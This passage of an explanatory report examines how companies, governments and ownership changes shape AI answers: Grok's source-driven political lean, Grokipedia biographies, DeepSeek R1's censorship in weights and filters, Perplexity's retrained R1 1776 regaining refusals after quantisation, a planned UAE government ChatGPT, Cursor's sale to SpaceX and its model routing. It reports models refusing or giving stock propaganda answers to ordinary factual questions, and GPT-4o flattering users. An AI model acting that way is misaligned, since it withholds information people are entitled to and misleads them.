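In the study, Grok's searches returned posts from X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers cut off its web access. Much of the Republican lean therefore seems to depend on what Grok retrieves, and may not show up in tests without search. It is unknown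 whether somebody at the company favoured those sources or the search system ranked them highly for such questions.

Begeek also reports that the researchers saw extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. This weakens the common assumption that the API gives outsiders the model without the company's additions. xAI has described a similar case from July 2025, when instructions missing from the published prompt affected Grok's answers. Publishing the prompt on GitHub helps outsiders only if the published text is complete.

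### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, shows every reader the same article, so researchers who study it avoid the problem of users getting different answers. xAI's model writes the articles, and the company presents the site as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians in February and November 2026. The second set, collected five days after the midterms, covered 1,614 people. For each sentence, a political text classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

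In February, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies hardly differed on average, and 53 percent of them leaned further right on Grokipedia. Across all 98,013 biographies of people of every kind, the average difference was only 0.002, so Grokipedia's biographies don't generally lean further right than Wikipedia's.

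To find out whether party was the real reason, Koch and Posztos used a score of how conservatively each member of Congress had voted, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For the 1,022 politicians with a score, the difference between the encyclopedias followed a straight line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative Republican with a score of 0.5 shifts about 0.18 to the right, and a very liberal Democrat with a score of −0.6 shifts about 0.07 to the left. Many Democrats fall near −0.3, where the two terms cancel out, which explains why Democrats as a group seemed not to move. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

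Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia clearly exaggerates differences, and it also moves the centre somewhat to the right. A politician with a perfectly centrist record gets a shift of 0.067 to the right. Whether this shift introduces a bias or removes one depends on where Wikipedia stood, which the comparison can't determine.

The classifier also has trouble telling an author's opinion from a description. Both encyclopedias report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law banning most abortions. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability that its author supports conservatives rises from almost zero to almost one, though the phrase could appear in a neutral article. Koch and Posztos acknowledge this limit, and add that they can't tell whether another company's model would have written the biographies the same way.

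The study's most direct test of Musk's influence was whether Grokipedia favoured politicians he had backed. His campaign group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans. These politicians' biographies leaned 0.172 further right on Grokipedia, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the group's money. The difference of 0.016 is well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test can rule out only a favour at least about half as large as the shift the other Republicans received. It also can't detect a preference of Musk's that affects every article, since the Republicans he didn't fund would benefit just as much.

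## One model under different companies and laws: DeepSeek-R1, R1 1776 and ChatGPT for the UAE

Outsiders can't tell why Grok stopped giving strong liberals strongly pro-choice answers, partly because they never had the weights of Grok 4.3. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so anyone with enough computing power can run R1, retrain it and compare the versions. Products built from the same weights share the same original training data and post-training. If they answer differently, at least one company must have changed something after it got the model.

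Comparing one model under different operators is close to an experiment, but a new operator usually differs from the old one in both aims and jurisdiction, as happened when Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu (2026) summarise the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 bans content that incites separatism or subversion or harms "the nation's image". Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. Under Article 21, violations are punished under existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

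The administration also audits models. According to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu cite, its teams look for a high rate of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content. Officials can therefore influence both training data and filters without owning the companies.

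### Refusals in the weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1 outside DeepSeek's own service, so the company's filters couldn't affect its answers. The model still avoided political questions about China, so the avoidance must be in the weights. Most of the researchers worked in Massachusetts, and no American law required R1 to avoid these questions, but moving a model to another jurisdiction doesn't alter its weights.

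R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these subjects it skipped the reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer that favoured the Chinese government. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification was certain.

To find such cases, Naseh and colleagues drew up a list of sensitive topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They collected prompts on those topics from Twitter and Reddit and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped every prompt that any of three other models treated as harmful, because most models refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to China. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, largely because many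 asked for something dangerous.

About 10,030 prompts remained that R1 censored and the other models did not classify as harmful. R1 gave stock answers to 97.3 percent and refused the other 2.7 percent. The researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so these figures don't show how often it refuses political questions in general. But they suggest that a study which counts only refusals will miss most of the censorship. Even among the questions that GPT-4o wrote, which were shorter than the social media posts, R1 refused only 7.8 percent. The regulator's interest in "appropriate responses" may partly explain why R1 gives mostly stock answers, which can satisfy an auditor where a refusal might not.

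### Blocking by the service

DeepSeek's own chat service also has filters, which aren't included with the downloadable weights. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured these filters in five Chinese services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a 2026 security conference. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each of the 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. They also recorded the data passing between the browser and the service, which let them distinguish a filter's block from a refusal written by the model.

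DeepSeek's filters blocked 88 of the 240 questions (37 percent) at least once. They blocked 230 of roughly 1,200 attempts (19 percent), so a person who asked a question only once would be blocked less often.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

All five companies are subject to the same Chinese rules, so the law alone can't explain why Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. Companies seem to have considerable freedom in how they comply. But Doubao may rely more on trained refusals, which this study did not count.

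The filters act at several points. Some block a question before the model receives it, as DeepSeek's did in all five attempts when the researchers asked in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. But 62 percent of DeepSeek's blocks came after the model had started to answer, and sometimes the text appeared briefly on the screen before an error message replaced it. The model's training allowed a correct and harmless answer to "Who is the leader of China?", but the filter removed it in at least four of five attempts in each language, apparently because it contained Xi Jinping's name.

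DeepSeek's service could also search the web, and it did so for some questions but not others. Of the questions that got past the first filter, it answered 88 percent when it skipped the search and 22 percent when it completed one. The search results included sites that China blocks, such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, so they may have put more forbidden material into the answers. Alternatively, the service may have searched more often for the most sensitive questions.

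In smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek blocked the same questions in all three places before they reached the model. DeepSeek applied Chinese restrictions to people abroad, much as LiveJournal applied its Russian terms to Americans. The study used DeepSeek's V3 model rather than R1, so its block rate can't be combined with the *R1dacted* results into one overall figure.

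### Chinese and other models compared

In the broadest comparison, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, with 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

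Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A long stock answer about Taiwan would not count, so the 36 percent refusal rate probably understates how often DeepSeek withheld information. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some refusals had no obvious political purpose. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks bear an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

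Censored Chinese training text does not seem to be the main reason Chinese models refuse more often. If it were, the language of the question should matter a great deal. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. American models have also learned from Chinese propaganda. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent. Yet the GPT models in Pan and Xu's study hardly ever refused.

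Chinese developers may also have had less money and computing power, or served customers who wanted something different. But these factors should affect answers on all subjects, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, also came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. This is weak evidence that the law had an effect, because it is only one model and its academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

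The smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 allow a comparison with fewer differences. DeepSeek made one of them by further training Llama-3.3-70B, an American model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on R1's output. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched both versions for subjects they refuse to discuss. They sorted subjects sensitive in China into 11 categories, including protests, human rights and the Chinese political system. DeepSeek's version refused all 11, and Meta's refused none.

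Meta had done the pretraining for both versions, so the difference must have come from DeepSeek's further training rather than from censored text in the pretraining data. It is less certain that DeepSeek intended this result, because the smaller model could have picked up the refusals from R1's answers along with the reasoning skills that DeepSeek wanted to pass on.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

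In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained R1 named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how the company made it. Perplexity first identified about 300 subjects that China censors and used them to develop a classifier, a program that could recognise censored subjects in several languages. It then used the classifier to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses.

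Perplexity then needed an accurate answer to each prompt, with the reasoning behind it. It reported that these answers were among the hardest things to find. It fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and the new answers.

In *R1 1776*, its public description of the model, Perplexity reports that it tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. The company concluded that R1 1776 was fully "uncensored". The model also performed about as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning, so the fine-tuning had not noticeably damaged those abilities.

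### Rounding brings the refusals back

R1 1776 has 671 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and rounding them to 8 bits each (quantising) halves that.

Perplexity also made a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 from DeepSeek's version of Llama, an American model. Rager and colleagues tested it with and without rounding its weights, so there are results for four versions of Llama.

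| Version of the 70-billion-weight model | Last company to train it | Sensitive categories refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 0 of 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | DeepSeek | 11 of 11 |
| R1 1776, 16-bit | Perplexity | None of the 10 that the 8-bit version refused |
| R1 1776, 8-bit | Perplexity | 10 of 11 |

The 16-bit version explained the Tiananmen Square protests and the crackdown that ended them. The 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and replied that it could not answer, just as DeepSeek's model did.

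Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in the service that Perplexity sold to programmers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that this service had been running a quantised version of the model, while the company had evaluated an unquantised version during development. Perplexity's test results may therefore have been accurate for the version it tested, but they did not cover the one its customers used. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

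This case also passes the reversal test unusually well, because the refusals appear with rounding and disappear without it, with no other change to the model. Probably nobody at Perplexity wanted the refusals back, since the company had advertised their removal. An outsider who noticed them in March 2025 could easily have blamed a new policy or pressure from China, but the cause was an attempt to save memory.

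A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, drew attention to the result in Rager and colleagues' paper and offered some explanations. One is that fine-tuning moved the weights by less than the size of a rounding step. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of the step:

rounded weight = step × round(weight ÷ step)

Suppose a weight is 0.52 in DeepSeek's model, Perplexity's fine-tuning raises it to 0.54, and the rounding step is 0.1. Dividing by the step gives 5.2 before fine-tuning and 5.4 after. Both round to 5, so both values become 0.5 and the fine-tuning has no effect on this weight. Real steps are much smaller than 0.1, but the changes from fine-tuning can be very small too.

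This can't be the whole explanation, because rounding enlarges some changes. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.54 to 0.56, the rounded weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.6. If the original weights are spread evenly between rounding steps, a change of 0.02 disappears in four weights out of five and becomes 0.1 in the fifth, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore adds a lot of noise to the changes made by Perplexity's fine-tuning, but it doesn't cancel them on average.

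The post also suggests that R1 1776 answered these questions through a brittle mechanism that small numerical errors could break. This explanation seems to fit the arithmetic better. Another suggestion in the discussion is that rounding moves the model back towards its old state because DeepSeek originally trained R1 at 8-bit precision. This may apply to the full R1, but it does not explain the 70-billion-weight version well, because that version began as Meta's Llama. The discussion proposes measuring how far the fine-tuning moved each weight, which would help to decide between these explanations.

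### Did Perplexity remove a slant or add its own?

Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the judges in its censorship test looked only for evasive or sanitised replies. A model can avoid both and still be biased. For example, R1 1776 could have passed even if it had argued for Taiwanese independence every time somebody mentioned Taiwan.

Perplexity clearly improved the model's answers to plain questions of fact. An account of the killings is more useful than a refusal to someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Taiwan's status is harder, because governments disagree about it and any replacement for R1's stock answer has to describe the dispute in some way. Perplexity chose the replacements, and according to The Decoder, it has not disclosed exactly where it got them, so outsiders can't check whether the sources were balanced.

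Rager and colleagues don't settle this either, because they looked for refusals and did not score the positions in the answers. A better test would ask both R1 and R1 1776 disputed questions and score the answers, as Timoneda did for abortion. It should include subjects that China doesn't censor, such as American foreign policy. If R1 1776 were more favourable to the United States than R1 on those subjects too, that would be good evidence that Perplexity had added its own slant. For now, the evidence supports the claim that Perplexity removed refusals, but there is little evidence on whether the new answers are neutral.

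### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

The fine-tuning that Perplexity used to move a model away from a government's official line can also move a model towards one. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT with G42, an AI conglomerate in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told Albergotti it was for the country's government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the government's national security adviser and the president's brother.

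Albergotti expected this version to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and perhaps to have content restrictions. A person who had worked on the project told him that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is one anonymous account of what the UAE wanted, and OpenAI may not have agreed to do it. OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model in post-training because building a separate one would have been too expensive.

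Everyone else in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, with restrictions on content that Emirati law prohibits. OpenAI planned to tell users when a restriction applied. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks the law.

OpenAI published its own account of localisation, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the same day. It lists limits that apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI builds with governments. Under these limits, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or allow anyone to use them for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

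OpenAI makes further promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may affect the language or tone of these products but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company will say in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything it adds.

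A chatbot that favoured the monarchy's politics would break the promise about the balance of facts, if that promise applied to it. The promise covers products provided directly to consumers, and its wording leaves unclear whether that includes a version OpenAI builds with G42 for government staff. If not, only the general limits would clearly apply, and a mild preference for the monarchy might not violate them. Yet the government version is the one for which Albergotti's source described political aims.

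Labels also work better for removed text than for a change in tone. OpenAI can attach a notice when a filter removes a paragraph about a banned subject. But if fine-tuning has made a model's answers generally more favourable to a ruler, no particular passage is missing, so it is hard to say where the notice should go.

The UAE does not control OpenAI but has some influence over it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, G42 is a partner in a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first project in OpenAI's programme for national governments. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that owns 15 percent of TikTok's American venture, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. These ties give OpenAI a commercial reason to accommodate the UAE, but they don't show that it has changed an answer to do so. OpenAI also adapts its products for governments with less contentious aims, such as Estonia's,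 where it is piloting a ChatGPT for students that follows the national curriculum.

OpenAI's business in the UAE has grown since February. Business customers there can now have the model run inside the country, though *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* (Middle East AI News) reports that the option supports only GPT-5.2 and that some supporting functions may still run elsewhere. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. Under one of them, its models help officials check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The models run in UAE data centres, and officials make the final decisions.

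OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring its models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. It is unclear whether the version Albergotti described will be among the products. Political questions would come up much more often in a school chatbot than in a tool for checking food permits. Local computing could also matter, because it gives Emirati officials something within their own territory to regulate. LiveJournal put its users under Russian law a few months after moving its servers to Russia. If the government version is used only inside government offices, outsiders won't be able to test it.

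### Questions about Putin in Russian

OpenAI plans to restrict ChatGPT according to each country's laws. A company can also restrict a chatbot according to the language of the question. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked Google's Bard (now Gemini), ChatGPT and Bing Chat about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics in three languages. Bard consistently refused Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's search engine could find the information.

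A restriction tied to language can affect people in countries whose laws don't require it. Russian speakers in Ukraine or Germany, for example, could get the same refusals as people in Moscow.

Bard's refusals also broadly matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks from Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. But Google is an American company, and Urman and Makhortykh present no evidence that Russia asked it to make Bard refuse.

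Google may have been cautious about politics in general. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about political figures from the United States and other developed countries, which does not suggest that Google was trying to please the Kremlin. It also found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often in Russian, while other companies' models did not clearly refuse more in their home language. Refusals in the home language are therefore somewhat better evidence of domestic pressure than refusals about a particular leader.

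However, the pattern can differ between products and sets of questions. Euronews (2026) reported that in a January 2026 study of seven Russian propaganda themes, Yandex's assistant Alice refused to answer the questions in English.

General caution may not fully explain Bard's refusals. Google may also have set stricter rules for Russian, or its filters may have worked less precisely in that language. Google's public statements are not enough to determine the cause, because Urman and Makhortykh later found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

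## Cursor, Manus and Grok Bot: products that run on other companies' models

Perplexity changed R1's answers by retraining it. The owner of a product built on other companies' models can change its answers without retraining anything, by switching to a different supplier or sending more requests to one it already uses. A supplier can also withdraw its model because it distrusts the new owner. In each case the product still works, but some of its answers come from a model that a different company trained under different rules.

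A product's overall behaviour is an average of its models' behaviour, weighted by how many requests each one handles. For refusals:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r is the product's refusal rate, w₁ is the share of requests sent to the first model, and r₁ is that model's refusal rate. Suppose a coding tool sends 70 percent of security questions to a model that refuses 2 percent of them, and 30 percent to a model that refuses 12 percent. The tool refuses 5 percent overall. If a new owner swaps the two shares, the rate rises to 9 percent, and if the first supplier withdraws, it rises to 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but coding agents do differ in what they refuse, how readily they delete files without asking, and which software they recommend.

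### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that writes and changes software. Its maker, the startup Anysphere, offered models from several companies alongside its own, called Composer. In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership to train models with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock (Fortune, 2026), and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete.

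Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones, including its upcoming Astra. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Under Musk's ownership, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

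Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, was already talking to OpenAI about a solution. When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced no new end date. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. It adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

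OpenAI's older models therefore stayed available in Cursor throughout, but the dispute kept Astra out of Cursor's standard service until December, when the whole GPT-6 family was added.

### What users could choose

An official list of Cursor's models from just before the sale is hard to find, so the June column below relies on token-plan.pages.dev's *Cursor*, an unofficial price guide, and may be incomplete. The November column comes from Cursor's *Available models* and *Models & Pricing* and leaves out many older versions.

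| Supplier | June 2026, before the sale | November 2026, after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | Composer 2.5 |
| xAI, later part of SpaceX | Grok Build 0.1 | Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, trained jointly with Cursor |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
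| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini models |
| Others | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hidden unless the user turns it on |

SpaceX kept a wide range of models in Cursor but changed who can use them. Cursor now comes as part of "The X Subscription", which also covers Grok and X. New customers on the free plan or the $8 plan can use only Composer and the three Grok models. Those who pay $30 a month or more can also use Claude, GPT and Gemini, but every request to those models costs extra. Customers on older plans keep a monthly allowance for other companies' models.

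Cursor's default model is less clear. The June price guide calls Composer 2.5 the default for everyday work. In November, Cursor described Grok 4.7 as its flagship and recommended Auto, a setting that picks a model for the user, for everyday tasks. Neither of its two pages names a single default, and the editor keeps the model a user last selected. A new subscriber on the $8 plan doesn't get Auto and must start with Grok or Composer.

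Business customers can use a more elaborate version of Auto, called Cursor Router, which sends each request to one of several companies' models. Administrators can block either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, but blocking both disables the router, and so does blocking Grok 4.6. Cursor says the router needs a powerful and cheap model. A company that doesn't want its code to go to Grok therefore can't use the router.

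### Did the sale cause the changes?

There is unusually good evidence that the change of control led to OpenAI's withdrawal. OpenAI cited the change, used a contract clause that applied only after one, and acted within two weeks. It may also have had a commercial motive. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, points out that the withdrawal would have helped Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

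IDC also says the buyer's identity mattered because Cursor produces a large stream of OpenAI's answers to programming problems, and a competitor could train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. SpaceX owns such a competitor. Nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

The shift towards Grok is harder to attribute to the sale, because it began earlier. On 8 July, five weeks before the purchase closed, Cursor released Grok 4.5 on every plan, though not yet in the European Union. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of edits to Cursor's documentation, records that Cursor created a usage pool for "First-party models" the same day and put Grok 4.5 in it. The log also shows that two weeks later Cursor renamed the pool "Cursor Models" and grouped the remaining models under "Other Models".

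Later that month some users found that Cursor was switching them from their chosen model to Grok 4.5. ZakThompsonEchelon (2026), in *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, reported that he got Grok when he selected GPT-5.6, even after he had disabled Grok, which his organisation had not approved. A Cursor employee replied that a bug had let a promotion for Grok 4.5 in new chats override users' choices. Cursor withdrew the promotion, but several people wrote that the problem continued. One said that Composer now stayed selected, but other companies' models still switched to Grok.

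Cursor evidently meant to promote Grok, but there is no evidence that it meant to override anybody. SpaceX did not yet own Cursor, so under a strict test of timing it would be responsible for neither the promotion nor any overriding. That seems too generous to SpaceX, which had already agreed to buy Cursor and had helped to train the model. But Cursor had its own reasons to favour a cheaper in-house model, and had been building Composer partly to depend less on outside suppliers. Without SpaceX, Cursor would probably still have steered users away from Claude and GPT, but towards Composer. The joint subscription with X is easier to attribute to the change of owner, because it makes little sense without common ownership.

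The evidence above covers only which models people could use. There seems to be no published test of whether Cursor's answers changed, for example in what security work it refused. Such a test would have to record which model wrote each answer, because during the July bug a researcher who selected GPT-5.6 could have been testing Grok.

### Anthropic, Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf is another coding tool that relied on outside models. In 2025, when OpenAI was reported to be buying it, Anthropic restricted its access to Claude. OpenAI never completed the purchase, so anyone looking only for changes after a completed sale would have missed why Windsurf's users lost access.

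Shah and Kalia reported that, hours after OpenAI gave notice, Anthropic said it would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor, although Cursor's new owner also makes a competing model. The analyst firm IDC infers that Anthropic didn't want to endanger its own access to SpaceX's data centres. That explanation is plausible, and the contrast with OpenAI suggests that a supplier's reaction depends on what else it buys from or sells to the new owner.

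Customers have little protection when a provider stops supplying its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that European rules on switching cloud services help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, at standard prices.

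### Manus under Meta and China

Manus is an agent that browses the web, edits files and carries out long tasks with little supervision. Its founders started it in China and incorporated it in Singapore. It ran on other companies' models, at first Claude from Anthropic and versions of Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would stop operating in China. China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation in January, and in March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

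The documented changes to Manus concern who owns it and where it is available. There appears to be no record of a change in its answers, content rules or supplier under Meta. Meta may have left its behaviour alone, or nobody may have tested it during the four months between the announcement and the order. Nobody could now tell which without a test from before December 2025.

Manus was a Singaporean company with an American buyer, but its founders were Chinese and had gone to Beijing for questioning, so Chinese officials could put pressure on them personally. China's stated concern was the export of technology and expertise, not anything the agent told its users. An order of this kind could still change a product's answers indirectly, because if it gives the product another new owner, each model supplier can decide again whether to keep selling to it, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

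### Claude inside Grok Bot

A product can also change model suppliers while its owner stays the same. Grok Bot, an agent that SpaceX launched in August 2026, originally ran only on the company's own models. On 7 October, Musk wrote that it would now use "the best back end model for any given task", including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Constantin (2026) points out in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that he gave no detail on which tasks would go to which model.

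The choice of model could matter a good deal for political questions. In Timoneda's tests, Grok 4.3 agreed with climate sceptics far more often than Claude did. If newer versions of both models behave similarly, a sceptic who asks Grok Bot about global warming could get agreement or a correction depending on which model SpaceX sends the question to. SpaceX could change the answer by editing a routing rule, without new training or a new system prompt.

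Musk announced the outside models, but when Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model on one from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. Cursor acknowledged this after users identified the base model. It has since said that Composer 2.5 is more than 85 percent its own work, but its price list still names only "Cursor" as the provider.

The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains. Behaviour can survive retraining, as the return of R1 1776's refusals suggests. Composer may also have acquired behaviour from a model that Cursor hasn't named. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company fine-tuned Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for the previous version, but doesn't disclose which model generated them. Inherited behaviour matters less in a coding tool than in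 a chatbot, since programmers seldom ask their editor about political topics such as Taiwan, but it could affect how an agent handles security work or risky commands.

### Whose rules apply to an answer in Grok Build

Users can tell from the name "Grok Build" which company sells the product, sets its prices and decides which models it offers, but not which company trained the model that wrote a given answer. The software the name refers to has also changed. In July, Grok Build was a separate SpaceX coding tool that ran in a terminal, a text-only window, and used Grok 4.5 by default, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Since the rename, the name has also covered the former Cursor editor, and even the terminal tool now offers models from Anthropic and Google.

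Selecting a model by name helps, but several companies' rules still apply. Someone who picks Claude Fable 5.1 gets a model that Anthropic trained, working through instructions and tools that the Cursor team wrote. If a request triggers one of Anthropic's security checks, Claude Opus answers instead. Anthropic also stores the agent's inputs and outputs to check for harmful use, and some customers must approve this storage before they can use the model. SpaceX doesn't set these conditions and presumably can't waive them.

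In Auto mode, Cursor hides the name of the model its router chose, "so you judge results on merit", unless a team's administrator decides to show it. In a forum thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a customer guessed that Composer 2.5 had handled a task because it finished so quickly. An employee replied that speed doesn't prove which model was used and offered to check the company's logs.

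The choice of model also depends on the user's country, because suppliers decide where people may use their models and Auto picks from those available in the user's region. Two colleagues in different countries can therefore type the same request into Grok Build and get answers from different companies' models, without any on-screen notice of the difference.

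## Which means of control acts fastest

Editing a routing rule, as SpaceX can for Grok Bot, is faster than training and releasing a new model. The means of control also differ in how many people they require, how far the change spreads beyond its target, how easy it is to undo, and what outsiders can find afterwards.

Companies seldom publish both when they made a decision and when users felt its effect. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It used two means of control against the same fault within two days, which allows an unusually direct comparison of their speed.

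### How OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| The next two days | Monitored early use and read users' feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Started restoring the previous version |
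| About 24 hours later | Finished restoring it |

OpenAI reports that the fault was clear "by Sunday", so the new prompt probably took effect less than a day after the decision to change it. The previous model was fully back one to two days after the prompt change, depending on when the work began on Monday.

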